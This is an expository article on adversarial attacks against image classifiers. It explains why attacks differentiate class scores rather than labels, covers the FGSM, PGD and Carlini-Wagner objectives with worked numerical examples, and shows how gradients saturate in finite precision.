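# Class scores and argmax labels: why adversarial attacks differentiate the scores

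## Scores, labels and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, the name of a class such as "dog" or "ship". A neural network classifier first computes a real number for each class, called its score, and then returns the class with the largest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by very little, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers have constructed such inputs for neural networks since 2013, mostly with methods that use the scores, rather than the label, to calculate the alteration. The scores change slightly with nearly every pixel, so their derivatives show an attacker which direction to change the image in. The label's derivative is zero almost everywhere, because the label is constant over whole regions of possible images and changes only at their boundaries.

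### From pixels to a label

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale every value to between 0 and 1, so an image is a point $x$ in $[0,1]^n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $n = 3{,}072$. The slides for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025) show a classifier that turns those 3,072 numbers into 10 class scores.

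Dhruv Batra's lecture slides at Georgia Tech include an example small enough to check by hand, in which a linear classifier has three classes (cat, dog and ship) and the image has four pixels. The pixels have brightness 56, 231, 24 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. For each class, the classifier multiplies every pixel's brightness by a weight, sums the products and adds an offset.

$$\begin{aligned} z_{\text{cat}} &= 0.2 \cdot 56 - 0.5 \cdot 231 + 0.1 \cdot 24 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1.1 \\ z_{\text{dog}} &= 1.5 \cdot 56 + 1.3 \cdot 231 + 2.1 \cdot 24 + 0 \cdot 2 + 3.2 \\ z_{\text{ship}} &= 0 \cdot 56 + 0.25 \cdot 231 + 0.2 \cdot 24 - 0.3 \cdot 2 - 1.2 \end{aligned}$$

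The scores are −96.8 for cat, 437.9 for dog and 60.75 for ship, so the label is "dog". The slide prints 61.95 for ship, which leaves out the offset. A deep network also ends in a vector of scores, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, one for each of $K$ classes. Much of the literature calls these scores logits. The network computes them through many layers, most of which multiply by weights, add offsets and then apply a simple nonlinear function, very often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

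The softmax turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

People read $p_i(x)$ as the probability that the image belongs to class $i$. The label map then throws away everything except the position of the largest entry:

$$C(x) = \arg\max_i z_i(x) = \arg\max_i p_i(x)$$

Both versions agree because the exponential function is increasing and all classes have the same denominator, so the softmax never reorders the classes.

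Here "score" always means a class score $z_i(x)$. In statistics and in the literature on diffusion models that generate images, the term "score function" has an unrelated meaning, the gradient of a log-density, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$.

### Many score functions, one label map

Adding 100 to each of the three scores above leaves the label as "dog". It also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because a factor $e^{100}$ appears in the numerator and denominator of the softmax and cancels. The constant can be any function $c(x)$ of the image, provided it is the same for every class. *ZeroPoint* (2026) adds that ordinary training does not constrain $c(x)$, because the training loss depends only on differences between class scores. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used this freedom to train a classifier so that the overall level of its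 scores expressed how likely the image itself was.

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number also doesn't change the label, but it changes the probabilities. With the original scores, the softmax probability of "dog" is roughly $10^{-164}$ below 1. Dividing all three scores by 100 makes the probabilities about 0.973 for dog, 0.022 for ship and 0.005 for cat. The rescaled classifier therefore appears less certain than the original, though both return the same label for every image.

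So a label map does not determine the scores behind it. Two classifiers with the same label map have exactly the same adversarial examples, because the definition uses only labels. But a calculation on their scores can work well for one and badly for the other. For example, an attacker might try to lower the score of the correct class. Adding $c(x)$ to every score changes the gradient of that score by the gradient of $c$, which could be anything, but does not change the gradient of the difference between two scores.

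### The attacker's goal

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Let $x$ be an image that the classifier correctly labels as $y$. An untargeted adversarial example is a nearby image $x'$ that receives any other label, so $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted one has $C(x') = t$ for a class $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand.

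"Nearby" needs a measure of size for the change $\delta = x' - x$. Two are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|$$

The $L_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank a pair of alterations in opposite orders. Turning one value from fully dark to fully bright gives 1 in both norms. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 0.031, about 8 steps on the 255-step scale, gives 0.031 in $L_\infty$ but 1.72 in $L_2$. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm matches human perception perfectly. They use these two, and a third that counts altered pixels, because earlier work had done so.

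The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the untargeted problem in this form:

$$\text{find } x' \text{ such that} \quad C(x') \neq y, \quad \|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round, fixing the target label and looking for the smallest $\|\delta\|_2$ that produced it. In either form, the attacker's goal is a constraint on the label.

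The margin restates that constraint in terms of scores:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x)$$

The four-pixel image has a margin of 437.9 − 60.75 = 377.15 if it really shows a dog, and −377.15 if it shows a ship. A negative margin means that another class scores higher than the correct one, so the classifier is wrong. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the opposite sign, and probabilities instead of scores, so a positive value there means a successful attack. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two largest scores are equal. An attacker who starts from a correctly labelled image has to reach the part of the boundary where the correct class is one of those two, and the margin there is zero. The size of a margin doesn't measure distance to the boundary, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger without moving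 the boundary.

Szegedy and colleagues defined a classifier that returns a discrete label and, separately, a continuous loss function for it. They called it a hard problem to find the exact smallest change $\delta$ that makes the classifier assign a target label $t$ to an image $x$. They therefore replaced the constraint on the label with a penalty. They minimised $c\,|\delta| + \text{loss}(x+\delta, t)$ and searched over the constant $c$ until the classifier returned the target label. This method worked on every network they tried, and the changes it found were quite unlike random noise. For one small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

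### Following the gradient

Direction therefore matters far more than size, and the standard way to find a direction is to compute a gradient. The gradient of a function at an image $x$ lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the function rises as that value rises and the others stay fixed. For the four-pixel classifier, the gradient of the dog score is the list of dog weights, (1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0), so brightening the third pixel by one unit raises the dog score by 2.1, while changing the fourth has no effect. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, but backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients during training, produces all the entries in one backward pass.

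An attacker therefore needs an attack objective, $L(x)$, to differentiate. It can be any differentiable function of the scores that tends to be higher when the classifier is closer to the mistake the attacker wants. The choice of $L$ matters a great deal, but the two standard algorithms work with any such function.

For small changes, $L(x + \delta)$ is approximately $L(x) + \sum_j g_j \delta_j$, where $g$ is the gradient. Suppose the budget allows each value to move by at most $\epsilon$. The sum is then largest when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where $g_j$ is positive and downwards where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

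$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

The attacker then clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1. For an $L_2$ budget, the best single step is $\epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, the gradient scaled to length $\epsilon$. If the function is a loss that falls as the classifier approaches a chosen target class, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such tiny changes suffice. If the gradient has $n$ entries of average size $m$, the aligned step raises the objective by about $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. With 3,072 values, entries of size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 1/255$ (a single brightness step), the total is about 1.2. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel and a typical total is about 0.02, which largely explains why the noise in the 2013 experiment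 was harmless. In their best-known picture, a change of 0.007 per value changed the label of a panda photograph to "gibbon". For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the step is exactly the most damaging change the budget allows. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it raised the error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

In a deep network, the straight-line approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many short steps and computes a new gradient at each. Despite the method's name, an attacker who wants to increase $L$ uses gradient ascent. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the procedure is as follows.

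1. Start at $x$, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of $L$ at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project back into the budget: wherever a value now differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, set it to the nearest allowed value, and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Check the label. If it is still correct, return to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

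With an $L_2$ budget, the projection shrinks the whole change $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ whenever it is longer. The attack uses the label only in step 5, to test for success, and uses $L$ to decide where to move next.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent are both ways to maximise $L$ within the budget, the first in one step and the second in many. Because the objective has many local maxima, projected gradient descent could get stuck, so they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better. This is evidence about how high the loss can go on their networks, which is slightly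 different from whether the label can change. Croce and Hein later found that projected gradient descent can fail and make a classifier look much more robust than it is. They traced failures to the fixed step size and the usual choice of $L$.

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. This figure is an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

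### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients of the scores by backpropagation. Carlini and Wagner assume this level of access. They call the assumption conservative but realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model may train a substitute, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original model.

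With score-based access, the attacker can submit images and read the scores or probabilities, but cannot see inside the model. Probabilities are nearly as useful as scores. Because $\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j$, they reveal every score difference, up to rounding, and hide only a constant common to all the scores, which doesn't affect the label. The attacker can estimate a gradient numerically by nudging one input value up and down and recording how the objective changes. Doing this for every value takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a single gradient on a small colour image. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, at which rate each step would take more than three minutes. Other methods estimate the gradient with fewer queries, but the number of queries remains the main constraint.

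An attacker with label-only access receives only $C(x')$ in reply to each query. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, called attacks with this access decision-based and argued that they matter most in practice, because deployed systems rarely expose their scores. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still uses the term "black-box" in its taxonomy of attacks. That term covers both score-based and label-only access, though they leave the attacker in very different positions. An attacker who sees only labels can test whether an altered image meets the constraint, but a failed attempt does not show how close the image came to meeting it.

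## A three-class classifier attacked by hand

A classifier with two pixels and three classes is small enough to attack with pencil and paper. The pixels have brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. The classes are A, B and C, with scores

$$z_A = 3x_1 \qquad z_B = 3x_2 \qquad z_C = x_1 + x_2$$

The attacker starts from the image $x = (1, 0.6)$, whose correct label is A. Its scores are (3, 1.8, 1.6), so the classifier labels it correctly, with a margin of 1.2.

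The score of C is always a third of $z_A + z_B$, so it is lower than the larger of those two scores unless both pixels are completely dark, which makes all three scores zero. The classifier therefore returns A wherever the first pixel is brighter and B wherever the second is, and the decision boundary is the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. C still gets some of the softmax probability, so it affects the gradient.

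### The slope of a label

To differentiate the label numerically, an attacker could number the classes 1, 2 and 3, move each pixel by 0.01, and see how much the label changes. Lowering the first pixel to 0.99 gives scores of (2.97, 1.8, 1.59). Raising the second to 0.61 gives (3, 1.83, 1.61). The label is 1 both times, as it is after the opposite moves, so every finite difference is zero. Yet each of these two moves raised $z_B - z_A$ from −1.2 to −1.17, bringing the image closer to class B.

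Larger moves don't help much. If only the second pixel changes, it must rise by 0.4 before the label changes to B. The slope is then (2 − 1)/0.4 = 2.5, which depends on the arbitrary choice of 2 as the number for B.

The same thing happens with any classifier whose scores are continuous. Suppose class $k$ has the highest score at an input $x_0$ and leads every other class by at least $g > 0$. By continuity, no score changes by more than $g/3$ within some radius $r > 0$ of $x_0$. Inside that radius, $z_k$ falls by at most $g/3$ and every other score rises by at most $g/3$, so $k$ still leads by at least $g/3$. The label is therefore constant around $x_0$, so its derivative there is zero.

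The 0-1 loss equals 0 when the label is correct and 1 when it is wrong. It depends on the input only through the label, so it is also constant inside each decision region, and its derivative there is zero.

On the boundary the derivative doesn't exist. At (0.8, 0.8), classes A and B tie at 2.4. Suppose the classifier breaks ties in favour of A. Raising the second pixel by any amount $h$, however small, then changes the 0-1 loss from 0 to 1. The ratio of change to step is $1/h$, which is 100 for a step of 0.01 and 1,000 for a step of 0.001, and it grows without limit as the step shrinks. (At a boundary between two wrong classes the label jumps but the 0-1 loss stays at 1, so its derivative is still zero.)

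An attacker can't rely on landing on the boundary either, because it has no volume. In the example, it is a line in a square. Many networks alternate linear layers with ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into pieces according to which ReLUs are active, and every score is a linear function within each piece (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*). Two different linear functions are equal only on a flat slice of the piece, which has zero volume. If two scores coincide across a whole piece, a fixed tie-breaking rule still gives a constant label there. So the derivative of the label is zero except on a set of inputs with zero volume.

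Training a classifier raises the same difficulty, with weights in place of pixels. Grosse's *Lecture 1, Part 3* explains that classification error cannot be the cost for gradient descent because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training needs a surrogate loss that is easier to optimise. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) states that attacker and defender would both like to optimise the classification error, but cannot use gradient methods on it because it is discontinuous.

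### One step across the boundary

The difference $z_B - z_A = 3x_2 - 3x_1$ does have a useful gradient:

$$\nabla_x (z_B - z_A) = (-3,\ 3)$$

The gradient shows that the attacker should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. A sign step of size $\epsilon$ produces the image $(1 - \epsilon,\ 0.6 + \epsilon)$, and B's score minus A's becomes $-1.2 + 6\epsilon$. This difference reaches zero at $\epsilon = 0.2$, where the image is (0.8, 0.8). At $\epsilon = 0.25$ the image is (0.75, 0.85), the scores are (2.25, 2.55, 1.6) and the label is B.

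Other directions are much worse. Changing both pixels by the same amount, up or down, leaves $z_B - z_A$ unchanged, and the label stays at A unless the image turns completely black. An attacker who only lowers the score of A, whose gradient is (3, 0), darkens only the first pixel and needs $\epsilon = 0.4$ to change the label.

Because this classifier is linear, its distance to the boundary is the gap between the scores divided by the length of the gradient:

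$$\frac{1.2}{\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2}} = \frac{1.2}{3\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.283$$

That is the distance in the $L_2$ norm. The nearest boundary point is again (0.8, 0.8), because the two gradient entries have equal size and the sign step therefore runs parallel to the gradient. In general, the best steps for the two norms differ. Roth and colleagues derive the best step on a linear function for every $L_p$ norm, including $L_1$, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. An $L_1$ attacker should change only the pixels with the largest gradient entries. Here the two entries are equal in size, so darkening the first pixel by 0.4, brightening the second by 0.4 or splitting the 0.4 between them all reach the boundary. The distance to the boundary is therefore 0.2 in the $L_\infty$ norm, 0.283 in $L_2$ and 0.4 in $L_1$.

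The attacker also has to consider class C. Robey and colleagues prove that searching for an adversarial example is equivalent to searching for the largest value of $z_j - z_y$ over every wrong class $j$ and every permitted change to the image. If that value is positive, the change that produced it gives an adversarial example. If it is zero or negative, no permitted change produces a clear misclassification.

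In the example, the largest value of $z_B - z_A$ within an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ is $-1.2 + 6\epsilon$. For C it is $-1.4 + 3\epsilon$, because the gradient of $z_C - z_A$ is (−2, 1). Both formulas hold as long as the second pixel has room to rise. With a budget of 0.15 the values are −0.3 and −0.95, both negative, so no adversarial example exists. The equivalence still holds for a deep network, but gradient ascent may miss the largest value, so a negative result shows only that the search found no adversarial example.

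### The cross-entropy gradient

Most attackers have taken the cross-entropy loss as their objective, because it is the loss that people already use for training. For an image with correct class $y$ it is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

An untargeted attack tries to increase it. Differentiating with respect to a single score $z_i$ gives $p_i$ from the logarithm of the sum, and a further −1 if $i$ is the correct class. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

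$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i - (1 - p_y) \nabla_x z_y$$

For the example, the softmax probabilities are 0.646 for A, 0.195 for B and 0.159 for C, and the gradients of the three scores are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Therefore

$$\nabla_x L = 0.195\,(0,3) + 0.159\,(1,1) - 0.354\,(3,0) \approx (-0.90,\ 0.74)$$

The cross-entropy gradient has the same signs as (−3, 3), the gradient of $z_B - z_A$, so a sign step is identical for both. An $L_2$ step on the cross-entropy points slightly away from the shortest path to the boundary because class C also contributes to the gradient. An attacker who follows that direction in a straight line crosses the boundary after a distance of 0.284 instead of 0.283.

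A short rearrangement separates the direction of this gradient from its size. Define the soft margin as

$$s(x) = \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j(x)} - z_y(x)$$

It resembles the negative of the ordinary margin, with the largest wrong score replaced by a smooth combination of all the wrong scores. Like the quantity it replaces, it rises as the image approaches a mistake. Taking the correct class out of the sum in the cross-entropy gives

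$$L = \log \frac{e^{z_y} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}}{e^{z_y}} = \log\left(1 + e^{s}\right)$$

The derivative of $\log(1 + e^s)$ with respect to $s$ is $e^s/(1+e^s)$. Since $p_y = 1/(1 + e^s)$, that fraction is just $1 - p_y$, and so

$$\nabla_x L = (1 - p_y)\, \nabla_x s$$

In the example, the gradient of the soft margin is (−2.55, 2.10). Multiplying it by $1 - 0.646 = 0.354$ returns (−0.90, 0.74).

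Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, proved this identity for gradients with respect to the weights as well as the image. They were designing a training method and had found the gradients of the ordinary margin unstable. When there are several wrong classes, the one with the highest score can change, and the gradient then jumps. This happens close to the example image. At (1, 0.6) the runner-up is B, but at (1, 0.4) the scores are (3, 1.2, 1.4) and the runner-up is C. As the second pixel rises past 0.5, the gradient of the best wrong score minus $z_A$ jumps from (−2, 1) to (−3, 3). The gradient of the soft margin changes gradually over the same range.

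Ding and colleagues also bounded the error of the smooth version. With $K$ classes, the soft margin is at least the exact difference between the largest wrong score and the correct one, and exceeds it by at most $\log(K-1)$. In the example, the soft margin is −0.60 and the exact difference is −1.2, so the error is 0.60, within the maximum of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

The soft margin therefore supplies the direction, and the factor $1 - p_y$, the total probability assigned to the wrong classes, scales the gradient. The factor is never negative, so it cannot reverse the gradient, but it shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class. In exact arithmetic this shrinkage would hardly affect an attack, because a sign step ignores the size of the gradient and a normalised $L_2$ step divides it out.

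### The same labels with larger scores

Multiplying all three scores by 100 gives the image (1, 0.6) scores of (300, 180, 160). No label changes and the boundary is still 0.283 away, but class B now has a probability of about $e^{-120}$, or $7.7 \times 10^{-53}$, and C has about $e^{-140}$.

Most neural networks run in 32-bit or lower-precision arithmetic, which cannot represent numbers this small. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that $e^{-\lambda}$ becomes zero once $\lambda$ exceeds about 103.3 in 32-bit arithmetic, 16.6 in 16-bit and 744 in 64-bit. The computer therefore stores 0 for $p_B$ and $p_C$, and 1 for $p_A$. All the coefficients in the cross-entropy gradient are then exactly zero, so the gradient and its sign are zero too, and projected gradient descent starting from the original image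 never moves. A test using this attack would record the image as robust under any budget, although a change of just over 0.2 per pixel alters its label.

Saturation makes the attacker's computed gradient inaccurate even before it reaches zero. The next table compares the exact gradient with the one a program gets in 32-bit arithmetic when it computes $p_A - 1$ by subtraction.

| Scores multiplied by | $1 - p_A$ | Exact gradient | 32-bit gradient |
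|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | (−0.90, 0.74) | the same |
| 10 | $7.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | ($-2.0 \times 10^{-4}$, $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$) | almost the same |
| 50 | $8.8 \times 10^{-27}$ | ($-1.3 \times 10^{-24}$, $1.3 \times 10^{-24}$) | ($+2.0 \times 10^{-29}$, $1.3 \times 10^{-24}$) |
| 100 | $7.7 \times 10^{-53}$ | ($-2.3 \times 10^{-50}$, $2.3 \times 10^{-50}$) | (0, 0) |

With a factor of 10, the gradient is thousands of times smaller than at the start, but the sign step still works. With a factor of 50, the gradient's first entry has the wrong sign. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent $8.8 \times 10^{-27}$ but not $1 - 8.8 \times 10^{-27}$, so the computer rounds $p_A$ to 1. The term that should darken the first pixel then becomes zero, leaving only a tiny contribution from class C, which would brighten it.

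That pixel is already at its maximum of 1, so the attack only brightens the second pixel. With a budget of 0.25, the attack ends at (1, 0.85), where the original scores are (3, 2.55, 1.85) and the label is still A. Taking more steps doesn't help, because $p_A$ still rounds to 1 at that point. Using 64-bit arithmetic wouldn't fix the attack on the classifier with a factor of 100 either. 64-bit arithmetic can store $e^{-120}$, but it still rounds $p_A$ to 1 and loses the same term.

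Yu and colleagues treat rounding and underflow together as relative errors in the gradient. They rank the classes by score and rewrite the untargeted gradient as a sum of differences between neighbours in the ranking. The difference between the top two classes has the coefficient $c(1 - p_{\max})$, where $c$ is the number that multiplies the scores and $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability after the multiplication. Increasing $c$ reduces $1 - p_{\max}$. For the example image, the product is 0.354 at $c = 1$, peaks at about 0.358 near $c = 1.13$, and then falls almost exponentially.

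None of this affects the score differences themselves. Croce and Hein note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) that multiplying the scores by an ever larger constant makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish at any correctly classified image, and that in finite precision it reaches zero at a finite constant. An attack that uses gradients of score differences, as theirs does, follows the same path whatever the constant. For the classifier with a factor of 100, the gradient of $z_B - z_A$ is (−300, 300), which gives the same sign step as before. The gradient of the soft margin is also very close to (−300, 300), provided the program computes it directly from the scores. The cross-entropy gradient loses this direction only because of the factor $1 - p_y$.

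The failure also occurs in real networks, most famously in those trained with defensive distillation. An attacker with access to the scores can often repair the attack by rescaling them before the softmax, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes.

### Choosing a target class

Suppose the attacker asks for class B specifically and tries to reduce the loss $L_B = -\log p_B$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the scores is $p - e_B$, where $p$ is the list of probabilities and $e_B$ has a 1 in the position of B and zeros elsewhere. The untargeted derivative was $p - e_A$. The formulas differ only in which class has 1 subtracted from it, but they behave very differently when the classifier is confident:

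| Scores multiplied by | Untargeted, $p - e_A$ | Targeted at B, $p - e_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.354, 0.195, 0.159) | (0.646, −0.805, 0.159) |
| 100 | (0, 0, 0) to 52 decimal places | (1, −1, 0) to 52 decimal places |

When the classifier gives A a probability near 1, the untargeted loss $-\log p_A$ is near its minimum, so it is almost flat where the attacker starts. The targeted loss is large at the same point and falls steeply until B has the highest score. Its gradient vanishes only as $p_B$ approaches 1, by which time the attack has succeeded.

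To reduce the targeted loss, the attacker moves against its gradient. With the original scores that direction is (−2.10, 2.26). With the scores multiplied by 100 it is (−300, 300), which is exactly the gradient of $z_B - z_A$ for the rescaled classifier, so confidence has improved the direction. Roth and colleagues derive this limit in terms of temperature, a constant that divides the scores before the softmax. A temperature of 0.01 therefore multiplies the scores by 100. As the temperature falls to zero, the targeted attack approaches what they call the "label flip" direction, which raises the target's score and lowers the current label's score by equal amounts and gives no weight to any other class. Yu and colleagues likewise find that the controlling factor in an unsuccessful targeted attack increases with the scale of the scores, but this part of their work is theoretical because their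 experiments include only untargeted attacks.

The targeted gradient survives only if the program computes the loss in a suitable way. Computed directly from the scores, it is

$$L_B = -z_B + z_A + \log\left(1 + e^{z_B - z_A} + e^{z_C - z_A}\right) = -180 + 300 + \log(1 + 0 + 0) = 120$$

Taking the largest score out of the logarithm avoids computing $e^{300}$, which is far too large for a 32-bit number. The two remaining exponentials underflow to zero, but they are negligible compared with the 1 they are added to, so the result is accurate. Differentiating this expression gives (1, −1, 0).

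If the program instead computes the probabilities first, it rounds $p_B$ to zero before taking the logarithm. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the loss is infinite. Backpropagation then multiplies the infinite derivative of the logarithm by the zero derivative of the softmax and returns an undefined value. Programmers sometimes prevent the infinity by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum such as $10^{-7}$. This makes the loss finite but constant around the image, so its gradient is zero. Rounding also limits an attacker with score-based access who receives only the probabilities. In principle the attacker can recover every score difference from their logarithms, but not a difference of 120, because the smaller probability has been rounded to zero.

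A large gradient also doesn't guarantee that the attacker can reach the target. With the original scores and C as the target, the derivative with respect to the scores is (0.646, 0.195, −0.841), which looks at least as promising as the one for B. But no image in the square has the label C, except possibly the all-black one, where all three classes tie. The attacker can raise the probability of C a little, but B's score prevents C from becoming the label.

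### From two pixels to a network

The example leaves out curvature. The gradient of each score is the same at every image, so a single gradient points straight at the boundary and the distance formula is exact. In a ReLU network, this holds only while the altered image stays in the same linear piece as the original. Outside that piece, some ReLUs switch on or off and the gradients change.

Roth and colleagues measured how quickly the linear prediction fails in a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They moved away from test images in random and adversarial directions, and compared the activations of the last hidden layer with the values predicted from the derivatives at the original image. The normally trained network departed from the prediction much more than one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples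 as well as ordinary images. The adversarially trained network stayed close to linear up to about the size of perturbation used in its training, even in adversarial directions. Its linear pieces were also larger around real images, but not around random inputs.

For an ordinary network, dividing the gap between two scores by the length of the gap's gradient only estimates the distance to the boundary, and a full-length step along the first gradient may miss it. The runner-up class can also change along the way, as it does in the example between (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.6). Projected gradient descent handles both problems by taking short steps, because the scores then need to be close to linear only over one step. The attack still needs an objective whose gradient the computer can represent at the first image.

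## Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven attack objectives

Szegedy and colleagues had used the cross-entropy loss to search for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen label. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner tested that loss against six alternatives. Some used the softmax probabilities, and others used the scores.

### From a constraint to a penalty

For an image $x$ and a target class $t$, the problem is

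$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The second constraint is easy to enforce by clipping, but the first is much harder. An optimiser usually measures how badly the current point violates a constraint and reduces the violation, or moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. It can't use the label to reduce the violation, because the label shows only whether the image meets the constraint and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Moving directly to the nearest image with label $t$ isn't possible either. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that a simple projection can enforce a limit on the size of $\delta$ but not a condition on the prediction.

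Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for a function $f$ that is at most zero exactly when the label is $t$. They moved it into the quantity to be minimised, with a constant $c > 0$ that sets its weight:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows what $c$ does. The attacker starts at (1, 0.6), targets class B, darkens the first pixel by $a$ and brightens the second by $a$. The squared $L_2$ distance is $2a^2$, and A's score exceeds B's by $1.2 - 6a$. If $f$ is this gap, replaced by zero once it becomes negative, the attacker minimises

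$$2a^2 + c\,(1.2 - 6a)^+$$

where $(e)^+$ means $\max(e, 0)$. Before the boundary, the slope is $4a - 6c$. With $c = 0.1$ the minimum is at $a = 0.15$, and the image (0.85, 0.75) still has the label A. Once $c$ reaches about 0.133, the minimum is at $a = 0.2$, on the boundary, and it stays there however large $c$ becomes.

It stays there only because $f$ stops at zero. If the attacker used the plain gap $1.2 - 6a$ with $c = 1$, moving deeper into class B would keep lowering the value being minimized, and the minimum would be at (0, 1), the corner of the square. Carlini and Wagner put this cut-off, called a hinge, into several of their objectives for that reason.

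Even with a hinge, a large $c$ can do harm in a deep network. The first steps of gradient descent then move in whichever direction reduces $f$ fastest, regardless of distance, so the search may end at an adversarial example much further away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found it best to use the smallest $c$ that produced the target label. In 70% of cases, the resulting distortion was within 5% of the lowest they found with any $c$, and in 98% it was within 30%.

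### The seven objectives

In the published list below, $p_i$ denotes the probabilities and $z_i$ the scores, which the paper writes as $F$ and $Z$. The softplus function, $\log(1 + e^u)$, is a smooth version of the hinge. The formulas subtract its value at zero, $\log 2$.

| Uses | Objective | Published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $f_1$ | $-\text{loss}_t + 1$ |
| Probabilities | $f_2$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t)^+$ |
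| Probabilities | $f_3$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} p_i - p_t) - \log 2$ |
| Probabilities | $f_4$ | $(0.5 - p_t)^+$ |
| Probabilities | $f_5$ | $-\log(2p_t - 2)$ |
| Scores | $f_6$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t)^+$ |
| Scores | $f_7$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t) - \log 2$ |

Two of these formulas are wrong in the published paper. The cross-entropy loss for the target is $-\log p_t$, so the printed $f_1$ equals $\log p_t + 1$, and minimising it would make the target less likely. The printed $f_5$ takes the logarithm of $2p_t - 2$, which is never positive, so it has no real value. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) acknowledged that he got two equations in the list wrong, but didn't say which. He left them uncorrected because he sees a paper as a record of its time, and he noted that the final attacks don't use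 them.

The errors may have come from an earlier draft, in which Carlini and Wagner listed objectives for untargeted attacks, which lower the probability $p_y$ of the correct class. There $f_1$ was $\log p_y + 1$, $f_4$ was $(p_y - 0.5)^+$ and $f_5$ was $-\log(2 - 2p_y)$. Replacing $p_y$ with $1 - p_t$ gives exactly the published $f_4$. The same replacement turns $f_5$ into $-\log(2p_t)$, which makes sense as an objective, and $f_1$ into $\log(1 - p_t) + 1$, which is not the usual cross-entropy loss for the target.

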